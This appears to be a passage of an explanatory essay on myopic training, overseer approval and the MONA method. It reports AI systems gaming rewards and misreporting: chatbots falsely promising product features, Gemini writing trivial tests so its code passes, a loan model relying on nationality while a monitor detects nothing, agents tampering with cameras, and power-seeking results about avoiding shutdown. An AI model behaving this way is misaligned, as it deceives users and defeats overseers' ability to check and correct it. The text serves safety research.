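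A rough prediction might preserve what is good about a plan and leave out the manipulative details. Ngo considers this possible but unlikely, because useful work often depends on details too. In his example, an overseer of rocket construction has to know months ahead which nuts and bolts the rocket will need. But she might approve a bolt because it meets a standard that suits many rockets, without predicting every detail of this one. So the manipulation argument also depends on how much an overseer can do with general rules.

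Turner defended approval on other grounds. If an agent maximises an imperfectly defined reward for giving him a fun day, the highest-scoring plan might involve taking over the world. If he instead has to approve each action as a step towards a fun day, a takeover requires many separate judgements to go wrong in the same direction. Ngo replied that the judgements aren't really separate, because the overseer answers the same question every time and could repeat the same mistake.

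Turner, who is known for theorems on when optimal behaviour involves seeking power, also warned against inferring much about what approval encourages from the fact that it can be formally rewritten as reward. If every action were given a random rating, a designer could construct a reward for which following those ratings is optimal, but nobody would expect the resulting behaviour to seek power. He argued that most reward functions favour gaining power, while most ways of behaving do not involve it. The behaviour that approval encourages therefore depends on how the overseer arrives at her ratings.

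Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, took a similar view of the word "myopic". He considers the learner's horizon a superficial feature, because a one-step learner can receive its ratings from someone who looks very far ahead. He suggested that a useful concept of myopic training would describe training in which small errors in the signal are unlikely to cause huge errors in the outcome. For example, a system might be trained to imitate a hierarchy of advisers, each of whom answers a question by passing parts of it to others. Independent mistakes in their answers would do limited damage, but a wrong conclusion about what people value, passed up from one adviser to the next, could spoil many answers at once. Demski did not know how to turn this distinction into a definition.

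### A distant state with the wrong rating

Shah's claim that small errors in approval rarely lead to catastrophe is easier to assess in a particular case. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a planner that looks for actions after which the cameras will show a good future, and tampering with the cameras is one way to get that footage. Suppose that the tampered state is five steps away and is really worth 0, but receives a reward of 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, that reward adds 100 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 59 to the value of heading there. If the best plan without tampering is worth 20, a full-horizon learner tampers with the cameras, and it would do so even if the mistaken reward were only 35.

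Now suppose an overseer rates the first step when the agent takes it, without knowing where it leads. Being fooled later doesn't raise that rating. If the agent happens to end up next to the cameras, the result of the last step may still fool her into rating that step at 100. A one-step learner would then tamper with the cameras whenever it was already beside them, but it would have no additional reason to go there. Shah is right about cases like this.

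The protection disappears if she waits until the end of the run to rate the individual actions. She sees the wonderful footage and gives all five steps credit for it. That adds 59 to the first step's rating if she discounts, and 100 if she doesn't. Shah had suggested that overseers could look at whole runs this way. Ngo objected that they would then assign credit just as the learner would have. Shah agreed that anyone worried about manipulation over a certain number of steps should give the ratings before that many steps have passed.

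The same calculation applies to good surprises. The table shows how much a state five steps away adds to the score of the first step.

| Who scores the first step, and when | State worth 0 but rated 100 on arrival | State really worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A full-horizon learner, from the reward | 59 | 59 |
| An overseer at once, without foreseeing the state | 0 | 0 |
| An overseer after seeing the whole run | 59 | 59 |
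| An overseer at once, foreseeing the state and judging it correctly | 0 | 59 |

An overseer whose lack of foresight protects her from the false 100 also misses the real one, just as she would have missed the value of move 37. Only the overseer in the bottom row gets both cases right, and to do so she has to judge the state better before the agent reaches it than she would afterwards. That is plausible in the camera example, because someone who reads the plan can see a step in which the agent covers the lens, while someone who watches the footage sees only happy people. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this kind of foresight for the ratings in their MONA method.

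Even when errors stay local, approval limits only how far they spread, not the damage one action can do. If an overseer wrongly approves the deletion of the only backup, that single mistake destroys the files. It is also unclear what counts as a small error. Ngo argues that the number of affected states is a poor measure, because one flaw in an overseer's judgment can distort many ratings. For example, an overseer who is too easily impressed by confident language may rate all five steps wrongly.

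### Feedback before and after the consequences

Sometimes an action is harder to judge in advance than afterwards because the agent controls what the evaluator believes. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. A chatbot that falsely promises 8K may get a better rating at the end of the conversation than one that tells the truth. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem by training chatbots on feedback given either before or after the consequences of a purchase.

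In their marketplace, each scenario has three products with prices and eight other features. The chatbot sees all of this, but the customer has to ask for it. The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer. It talked to two versions of the chatbot, decided in each case whether to buy something, and said which service it preferred. In one condition it gave its preference right after deciding, and in the other it first received a simulated outcome, such as whether the product had the required feature. Liang and colleagues trained two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 such comparisons per task.

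The researchers measured the customer's true utility separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 gets 0.8. When Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate feedback, the customer's satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. Both rose when the feedback came after the simulated outcome. Tests with Llama-3-8B on restaurant recommendations and course advice gave similar results.

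Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, each with 100 people. Participants decided whether to buy a product, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements and chose whether to keep it. Finally, all participants gave a second rating.

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on feedback after outcomes |
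|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before the outcome, people were about equally happy with both chatbots, although one served them much worse. For that chatbot, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the first rating and true utility. Training also seems to have had effects beyond shopping. The original Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 on a set of hallucination tests. It averaged 0.43 after training on immediate feedback about shopping and 0.50 after training on feedback given after outcomes.

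These results are strong evidence against asking customers for on-the-spot ratings. They are weaker evidence against Christiano's proposal, because the customer in the experiment had less information than the chatbot. Christiano requires the overseer to have all the information the agent has. An overseer with the product table could have caught the false promise before anyone bought a television. But Christiano's condition is demanding, because people often use AI systems for information they don't have themselves.

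The experiment also doesn't show that waiting is always safer. Liang and colleagues explain the benefit of waiting by comparing two expected utilities. Immediate feedback depends on what the evaluator believes after the conversation. If a false promise leaves her 90 per cent sure that the cheapest television has 8K, she expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 from buying it. If the chatbot tells the truth, she buys nothing and gets 0, so the lie looks better. Once a simulation shows her that the television lacks 8K, the lie is worth −1 and the truth is still worth 0.

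The simulation works because the chatbot can't influence it. The simulated outcome comes from a world model that doesn't use the chatbot's claims as evidence, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting them, even if the world model is sometimes wrong. An agent that acts in the real world can often influence what its overseer will see later. If it can tamper with the cameras, an overseer who waits for the footage will give it the 59 points that an early rating would have withheld. The purchases were also simple, and Liang and colleagues note that multi-stage processes may need a more elaborate simulation.

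### What people's preferences measure

Much of the human feedback used in training comes from people who compare two short segments of behaviour and pick the better one. An algorithm then fits a reward function to many such choices. Researchers usually assume that people compare the rewards collected within the segments. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, examine what happens if people instead compare regret, which is how far each segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. A segment's regret is the negative of the sum of its advantages under the best policy.

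The difference matters in the earlier choice between A, which earns 1 and ends the task, and B, which earns 0 but leads to a reward of 3. The usual formula for the probability that the person prefers B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is B's score minus A's. If she counts only immediate rewards, d is −1 and the probability is about 27 per cent. If she compares advantages, which are 0 for B and −1.7 for A, d is 1.7 and the probability is about 85 per cent.

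In earlier work from 2022, Knox and other researchers found that the regret model fitted a set of real human preferences better than the reward model did. This somewhat supports Shah's view that people find it natural to judge decisions. It also supports Ngo, because an advantage depends on what happens later, so someone who prefers B for its advantage is already thinking about consequences. The better fit doesn't mean that people's predictions are accurate. The regret model assumes that people know what the best behaviour would achieve, but the shoppers with the dishonest chatbot didn't know this.

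If people do compare regret, the function that developers fit and call a reward is an estimate of the advantage. Treating it as a reward would be harmless if the estimate were exact, because exact advantages work as rewards for a learner with any horizon, but learned advantages contain errors. Suppose the best action in each of two neighbouring states scores 0.1 instead of 0. A learner that adds up its scores without discounting gains 0.2 each time it moves from one state to the other and back, so it may never finish the task.

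Knox and colleagues show that such errors change the learner's behaviour only if the highest score in some state differs from 0, and that the damage depends on how much the learner can collect by going round in a loop. They recommend taking the highest-scoring action in each state instead of adding up the scores. They interpret chatbot training in the same way. Developers often fit a reward function to preferences about parts of a conversation, then use it with a discount factor of 0, as if each reply were a separate task. This is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, but correct if they are advantages.

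What people see can also determine whether they judge outcomes or decisions. If two segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and chance plays no part, comparing their regret gives the same preference as comparing their total reward. A developer who shows people complete runs is therefore collecting judgements of outcomes, but she may be collecting judgements of decisions if she shows them fragments and asks the same question.

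## Whether training on single decisions makes a short-sighted planner

Myopic optimisation, or training with a horizon of one step, limits which rewards can reinforce an action, but not what the trained system calculates before it acts. *Myopic cognition*, or reasoning that doesn't consider later consequences, is a property of the system rather than of its training.

Training on single decisions can favour looking ahead. Suppose an overseer prefers action B to action A because B leads to C. A network could memorise her choice for one state, but memorising fails if she judges millions of states and then tests the network on new ones. The network may then do better by working out where each action leads, as she did. Training depends only on the network's answer, so it can't directly penalise looking ahead.

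### Chess networks trained on an engine's judgements

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to play chess without any search during play. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16, a very strong chess program, analyse them. They then compared three kinds of label:

- State value: Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning from a position. The network scores the position after each legal move, and the player picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off.
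- Action value: Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after a particular move. The player picks the move with the highest score.
- Expert move: the move Stockfish rates best. The player picks the move to which the network gives the highest probability.

The largest network learned action values and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Its rating against other programs was only 2299. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, where a puzzle counted as solved only if the network found every move of the solution. Memorisation can't explain these results, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

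To compare the labels, Ruoss and colleagues used smaller networks. The ratings below are relative to the network trained on expert moves.

| Label | Rating, same number of games | Rating, same number of labels | Puzzles solved, same number of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | +492 | +252 | 83.3% |
| State value | +257 | +264 | 77.5% |
| Expert move | 0 | 0 | 65.7% |

A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so the same games provide about 30 times as many action values as state values. When each network was trained on 40 million labels, the advantage of action values over state values disappeared. The network trained on expert moves remained about 250 Elo points behind, which means the other two would score about 80 per cent against it.

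Ruoss and colleagues think this gap remains because an expert move contains less information than a value. They suspect that training on Stockfish's preferences over all the moves would close most of the gap, but they didn't test this. The other two networks also use more computation during play, because they run once for every legal move instead of once per position, which may explain part of their lead.

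The experiment shows that a network can learn to make far-sighted choices from labels for single positions and moves, especially if the labels include values. It doesn't compare outcome training with decision training, because all three kinds of label come from Stockfish's search and none depends on who won the game.

These networks have one weakness that looks like short-sightedness. When Stockfish finds a forced win, the label is 100 per cent, whether the win takes three moves or five. The network may therefore switch from one winning plan to another and end up with a draw. The corridor robot had the same problem at γ = 1, where a detour did not reduce its return. Ruoss and colleagues worked around the problem in chess by using Stockfish to choose the move when the top five moves all scored above 99 per cent.

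### Look-ahead in a chess network

Strong play doesn't show whether a network looks ahead or recognises patterns that usually go with good moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues investigated this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using Leela Chess Zero, a program that combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search. They switched off the search and studied only the network that proposes moves. That network had learned by imitating the results of an earlier version's searches, which is a form of decision training.

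In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on the square g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its processing of h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move. To test this, the researchers made a slightly altered version of each puzzle in which a different move was best. They ran the network on both versions and copied its internal activity for a single square from the altered run into the original run.

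Copying the activity for the square of White's second move in the tenth of the network's 15 layers reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The average reduction for the most influential of the 61 unrelated squares was only 0.55, which would lower 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

The researchers also found a connection that often carries information from the square of the second move to the square of the first. Setting the strength of this connection to zero reduced the log odds by over 1.5 in more than 10 per cent of puzzles, which is equivalent to a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. The network has about 1.5 million such connections. A simple program could also identify the planned second move from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for an untrained copy.

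This is strong evidence that the network uses information about a later move to choose the current one. However, Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles likely to require look-ahead. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. They also followed only the best line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several lines. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found evidence that the network considers alternatives and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varied greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override the network's look-ahead, so the network may work out a good continuation and still play a different move.

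### Language models that prepare for a later word

Language models first learn to predict the next word of existing texts. This training is short-sighted about the model's choices, because the text supplies the next word whatever the model predicted, so the model can't make later words easier to predict by choosing different earlier ones. But the model reuses its internal calculations for one word when it predicts later words, and training adjusts those calculations to improve the later predictions too.

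In 2025, Jack Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku a couplet's first line, which ended in "grab it". The model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit", and internal features associated with "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" while the model was writing 25 other poems, and the line ended with the corresponding word in 70 per cent of cases.

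The intervention matters because reading a future word from a model's activity doesn't prove that the model is planning. For example, an observer could predict many future outputs of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore separates information that is compatible with planning from information that affects the output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require a representation both to cause a particular word to appear later, which they call forward planning, and to cause the model to write words that lead up to that word, which they call backward planning.

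They tested this in the Qwen-3 family of language models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. When the model had been right, switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. When it had been wrong, multiplying the activity of those features by five made "an" more likely. Of the five models whose features they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably wrote "an" where it was needed, and the two smallest always wrote "a".

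Couplets gave weaker results. When Hanna and Ameisen inserted features for a new rhyme, the larger models used it in about 40 per cent of cases, and the words before the rhyme also changed. They then removed the last word from the old and new versions of each line and had the model complete both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often for both versions, so the changed words hadn't made the rhyme more likely. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that similar steering affected both forward and backward planning in 23 models with up to 32 billion parameters. In tests on an artificial grammar, *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models prepared mainly for the next few words.

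Hanna and Ameisen suggest that next-word training puts little pressure on models to plan backwards. If a model fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text supplies "an" anyway. In reinforcement learning on its own text, a model has to continue from its mistake, so it may face more pressure to plan. Their experiments don't test this explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku and these Qwen models also had further training after next-word prediction, so their planning could have come partly from that.

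### Plans in an agent trained on outcomes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in world model or search procedure.

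The researchers trained simple programs to predict from the agent's internal activity whether it would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions often traced complete routes from boxes to targets. In one case, the agent started to form a short route that wouldn't work and then replaced it with a longer one. It also built routes from both ends at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When the researchers changed the internal representations of these routes, they could get the agent to form and carry out a different plan.

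The Sokoban agent's rejection of a bad route is evidence that it evaluates plans. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether Leela does this. But the result doesn't show that outcome training produces more planning than decision training, because the Sokoban agent also has a memory and processes each position three times before moving, while the Leela network makes a single pass. A fair comparison would use the same kind of network and the same game for both kinds of training.

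### Far-sighted behaviour from an outer training loop

Far-sighted behaviour can also appear in a system that doesn't look ahead. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if some behaviour could improve a learner's performance but its training wouldn't teach it that behaviour. For example, a news recommender could make its users easier to predict by changing their interests. A recommender that learns only from its immediate accuracy may have no tendency to do this. Krueger and colleagues found that changing the training procedure can reveal such an incentive, even if the reward stays the same.

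One of their tests uses a learner that consists of two adjustable numbers. At each step, it predicts two random quantities that average zero, so the intended answer is zero for both. But if its prediction for the second quantity is above 0.5, the first quantity will be exactly zero at the next step. Suppose both quantities normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero for both then has an average total squared error of 2. If it instead always predicts zero for the first and slightly over 0.5 for the second, its error is about 1.25.

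Ordinary training adjusts both predictions to reduce the current error, which pulls them towards zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. A learner that happens to predict over 0.5 benefits from its own earlier prediction when the learners are compared, so the method tends to copy it, although each learner still trains only on its current error. Adding population-based training led to high rates of failure.

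In another test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Suppose cooperating lowers the current reward by 1 and raises the next round's reward by 2. An agent with γ = 0 should defect, because cooperating only helps later. Population-based training could again reveal the incentive to cooperate, but so could Q-learning, even though it has no outer loop. This may happen because an agent that usually repeats its last move mostly cooperates after cooperating and defects after defecting. It then gets about 1 when it cooperates and 0 when it defects, so cooperating looks better even though defecting would give a higher reward in any single round.

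Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which recommendations could change users' interests. Population-based training made those interests shift earlier, faster and further. Ordinary product development might have a similar effect if a company runs several recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks.

As a remedy, they moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that if one learner invested in the future, a different one would benefit. This worked in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation. Setting γ to zero is therefore not enough to guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Developers also have to check what other parts of the training process select for, and over what period.

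### The period training covers and the period a model cares about

How far a system looks ahead is also separate from how far its goals extend. A chess network might consider the next few moves solely to get the current one right. Carlsmith uses the term "incentivised episode" for the period over which training can directly reward or punish a model for the consequences of its actions, and he distinguishes this from the period the model cares about.

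If training accounts for consequences up to a month after each action, the episode lasts a month. No training process can punish a model for ignoring the year five trillion. A model might still come to care about that year, but training would penalise it whenever it gave up reward within the month for it. This penalty wouldn't correct a model that deliberately played along with training. Carlsmith thinks goals beyond the episode are somewhat more likely after long episodes, because the model gets more practice reasoning about distant consequences, but he describes part of this view as a hazy intuition.

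Short episodes can also produce long-term goals. Suppose a company wants a model to maximise next year's profit, so a supervisor rates each action immediately by how much she expects it to add to that profit. The model might learn to pursue next year's profit, although nothing that happens next year affects its training. It might instead learn only to get high ratings from the supervisor.

Her forecasts may be less precise than the actual results. She may foresee that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not that it will harm other people. A model that cares about those people and one that doesn't could then receive the same ratings. Carlsmith thinks this makes it easier to instil a dangerous long-term goal by accident. The same concern could apply to the ratings in MONA.

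### Proposals for myopic cognition

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has proposed a definition under which an agent thinks myopically if its goal concerns only its own output, not the effects of that output. Such an agent can still look ahead. Leela could count as myopic under this definition if its only goal were to name the move that a search would choose.

Hubinger's main example is a model that tries to give the same answer as the hierarchy of advisers in the previous section. The advisers might plan decades ahead, and the model would benefit from their foresight by copying their answers. He therefore thinks such a model could compete on long tasks without long-term goals of its own. He hopes this would prevent deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training to pursue other goals later.

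To train such a model, an overseer would write her own answer without seeing the model's, and an automatic measure would score how similar the two answers are. A manipulative sentence couldn't influence her, because she never reads it, whereas an overseer who gives approval has to look at what she is rating. But the model would need to minimise only its error on the present answer. If it minimised its total error over all of training, it might give simpler answers now to make its later work easier. It would then resemble the learner in Krueger's test that accepts a larger error now for a smaller one later.

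One objection is that training may not distinguish this model from a far-sighted one. A model that copies advisers who are pursuing a goal has to reproduce some of their reasoning about it, and a model that adopted the goal itself might give the same answers and get the same score. In an online discussion of the proposal, one participant said that he, Demski and Ngo all saw benefits in myopic cognition but doubted that myopic training was likely to produce it. Ngo expects that training over long horizons could produce myopic cognition at least as well, and Hubinger also finds it plausible that such training could work.

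Demski objects that an agent trained on single decisions could still act like a long-term planner if it learned to imitate one. An agent that collects berries and seeks approval over a long period might build something now that will help it fool its judge later. An agent that wants approval only for its present action would have no such reason, but it would build the same thing if its training taught it to copy the far-sighted agent. Hubinger replies that an imitator still differs from an optimiser, because it would also copy any odd habits of the original. He is right about the difference, but it offers no protection if the original is dangerous. Demski would therefore define myopic training by the effects of small errors, as described in the previous section.

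Researchers would also need a way to check whether a model is myopic in Hubinger's sense. His definition allows look-ahead, so they would have to find out what any look-ahead in the model is for. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing the causes of a general action, such as a refusal or a piece of advice, when no single word would reveal a hidden goal. They think existing methods can do this, but few researchers have tried.

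## How far ahead training optimises, and reward hacks that take several steps

A one-step horizon limits what training can reward, though the system can still look ahead. With a longer horizon, training can reinforce an action that achieves nothing by itself if it makes a later reward possible. Agents learn useful plans this way, but they can also learn multi-step reward hacks, in which early actions prepare for a reward that the designers would not want to give.

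### Why far-sighted agents tend to keep their options open

Some preparations are useful for many goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available, which they treat as a form of power.

A small example shows the idea behind the proof. An agent must choose between two doors and can't turn back. The left door leads to a hall whose only exit is to room X, and the right door leads to a hall with exits to rooms Y and Z. The agent stays forever in whichever room it enters. Each hall and room has its own reward, which the agent collects for every step it spends there.

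If an arrangement of rewards makes the left door the better choice, swapping the rewards of the two halls and swapping those of X and Y makes the right door better, because the routes to X and Y have exchanged their total rewards. Every arrangement that favours the left door therefore has a counterpart that favours the right one, so the right door is optimal in at least half of all arrangements.

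An agent with a horizon of one step compares only the two halls, so the extra exit makes no difference to it. If all the rewards are different, each door is best in half of the arrangements. An agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future compares only the final rooms. X has the highest reward of the three rooms in a third of the arrangements, so the right door is best in the other two thirds. With 99 rooms behind the right door, that share would rise to 99 per cent. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that the general result holds at any discount rate, so discounting can shrink the right door's advantage but can't reverse it.

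If room X stands for being switched off, the same reasoning means most reward functions give a far-sighted agent a reason to avoid it. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent avoids a particular final state, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the guaranteed share of reward functions for which this happens from a half to three quarters.

These results are based on counting reward functions, but developers don't choose reward functions at random, and the agent would go left if the reward for X were high enough. The results also hold only in environments with the right symmetry. The original theorem describes optimal policies, which trained systems only approximate, although *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned policies. Power in this sense can also be harmless, as when an agent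 merely has two exits to choose from.

### What MONA rewards

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a method for training far-sighted behaviour without reinforcing the preparations for a hack. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

r(s,a) + expected discounted sum of all later rewards

Farquhar and colleagues replace the second term with an overseer's approval:

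r(s,a) + approval(s,a)

The approval is her estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. She can take as long as she likes and consult other people or AI systems, but she must not base the estimate on what the action led to. This rules out the success rates often used to label reasoning steps.

If the approval equals the next state's value under the best policy, MONA finds the best policy. This restates the earlier equivalence between one-step and full-horizon learners, with the Q-value split into two parts. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval equals the next state's value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert.

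MONA can still miss the best plan, as in the earlier choice between A and B. If the expert would follow B with D, the approval for B is too low, so MONA picks A even though B followed by C is better.

### Which later events an agent gains from controlling

Farquhar and colleagues describe the effect on safety with a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to show which variables affect which others. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could do better by setting that variable directly. This happens when arrows in the diagram lead from the agent's action, through the variable, to a score that training maximises.

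An action affects its immediate result, which affects the next state, and so on to the end of the task. Each state affects its own reward, and ordinary training counts all the rewards, so the agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward. Training with MONA counts only an action's immediate reward and its approval, so the agent has an incentive to control those two scores and the action's immediate result, but nothing later.

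A planner trained on approval of its immediate decisions can still gain by making an action look more useful than it is, but it no longer gains by arranging now to receive undeserved approval later. The proof assumes that later events don't affect the approval. If they did, the diagram would need an arrow from them to the approval, and the planner would again have an incentive to control them.

The theorem also covers only what training rewards. A model might have long-term goals from another source, such as earlier training that gave it a certain character, and MONA would not necessarily remove them.

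### Two experiments with language models

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA on two tasks, each with two steps, using the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both methods received the same rewards at both steps, and the score for the first step served as the approval. The methods differed only in horizon, because ordinary training also used the second reward to reinforce the first step and MONA did not.

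In the first task, Gemini wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another copy of Gemini scored the tests. It was told to check that each test was valid and correct, but not that the tests covered the whole problem. The code's reward was the share of those ten tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the code. The researchers trained on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation, with separate, reliable tests to measure the code's actual quality. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they instructed it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

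Each method ran with ten random seeds. Ordinary training achieved the higher measured reward, but the model had learned to write tests that were too easy, and its code did badly on the reliable tests. MONA achieved a lower measured reward but produced better code. Models under both methods tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

Suppose, for example, that a thorough set of tests scores 1 and an easy set scores 0.9, and the model's code would pass 70 per cent of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones.

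| What reinforces the first step | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| MONA: the score for the tests | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Ordinary training: both scores | 0.10 + 0.70 = 0.80 | 0.09 + 1.00 = 1.09 |

MONA trains the model to write thorough tests only because they score slightly higher than trivial ones. If both scored 1, the training would not push the model towards either. The podcast host Daniel Filan raised this problem in an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. Lindner replied that the team had never run the experiment with a reward for correctness alone. He thinks the rater probably gave fuller tests higher scores despite its instructions, much as a person would find a trivial set of tests odd. He also expects that a model that doesn't already write trivial tests would have no incentive to start. The experiment is good evidence that a longer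 horizon can teach a hack, but MONA's success also depended on a rater with roughly the right preferences or a model that already had good habits.

In the second task, the model had to decide on loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. It first rewrote each application to leave nationality out, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers made up the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

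Over five seeds, MONA reached about that limit and ordinary training exceeded it, although the monitor penalised almost nothing in either case. When the researchers changed only the applicants' nationalities, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply and MONA's did not. The ordinarily trained model's decisions therefore depended on nationality, even though the monitor detected no mention of it.

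It is less clear that the monitor taught the model to hide its use of nationality. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still didn't mention nationality, and its decisions still depended on it. They suspect that the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. The reward for correct decisions seems to have produced most of the behaviour.

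The hack also did not always need two coordinated steps. The researchers tested this by having an untrained copy of Gemini decide on the rewritten applications. Early in ordinary training, the copy got much of the same benefit as the trained model, so most of the cheating happened in the first step. Later, the trained model did much better than the copy because its second step had adapted to its first.

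A longer horizon doesn't always produce a hack, either. In another experiment, where two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, the researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried such arrangements but abandoned them and ended up bidding to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers blame the training set-up, which was more complicated than in the other tasks, and consider the result inconclusive.

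### Horizons between one step and the whole task

The third main experiment, Camera Dropbox, uses a simple simulated world where the researchers could vary how far ahead training optimises. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole on a four-by-four grid. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01. An agent that interferes with the camera can push in both boxes and collect the reward twice. An intended solution that takes 10 steps would earn 0.9, while a hack that takes 20 would earn 1.8.

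The researchers based the approval on the value of each state under a policy that does the task as intended. An agent trained with this approval and a horizon of one step pushed in one box and left the camera alone. With a long enough horizon, it learned the hack. The researchers also started with an agent that always interfered with the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. This shows that MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

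Between these extremes, a developer can choose a horizon of M steps. Training then counts the rewards for the next M steps in full, adds the approval at the end of that period and ignores everything later. Setting M to 1 gives MONA, and ordinary training sets M to the length of the task.

In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons produced more hacking but also tended to help the agent complete the task. When the researchers made interfering with the camera take more work, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. In practice, developers wouldn't know how many steps a hack requires, so they would have to choose M cautiously.

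Intermediate horizons were useful when the approval was inaccurate. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the one-step agent performed the task less reliably. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon long enough for the agent to do well and short enough to prevent hacking. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than with very inaccurate approval. Approval from an overseer who has little idea which actions are useful may therefore be worse than no approval.

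An agent that optimises over M steps can still carry out a longer reward hack if the first part happens to earn a good reward by itself. Farquhar and colleagues think agents would rarely find such hacks by accident, but this depends on the environment. A longer horizon also doesn't always raise the total reward. They constructed a problem in which a one-step learner earns the maximum of 91 and a two-step learner earns −91, because the two-step learner pursues a reward at the end of its horizon that leads to a large loss beyond it.

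### Approval from predictions and from outcomes

MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on the actual outcomes of the agent's actions. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct the approval, ordered roughly from the one they expect to be safest to the one they expect to be least safe.

| Where the approval comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help her finish the task herself | She rejects plans that she couldn't carry out |
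| She predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does | She rejects plans whose point she can't see |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the forecast for her | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that the agent won't deserve it |
| She finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward she gets | The agent can steer her into completing a hack without noticing |
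| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | This is equivalent to ordinary training |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases and regard the scores in their two language-model experiments as examples of it. The second option allows more than the first because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have devised or carried out.

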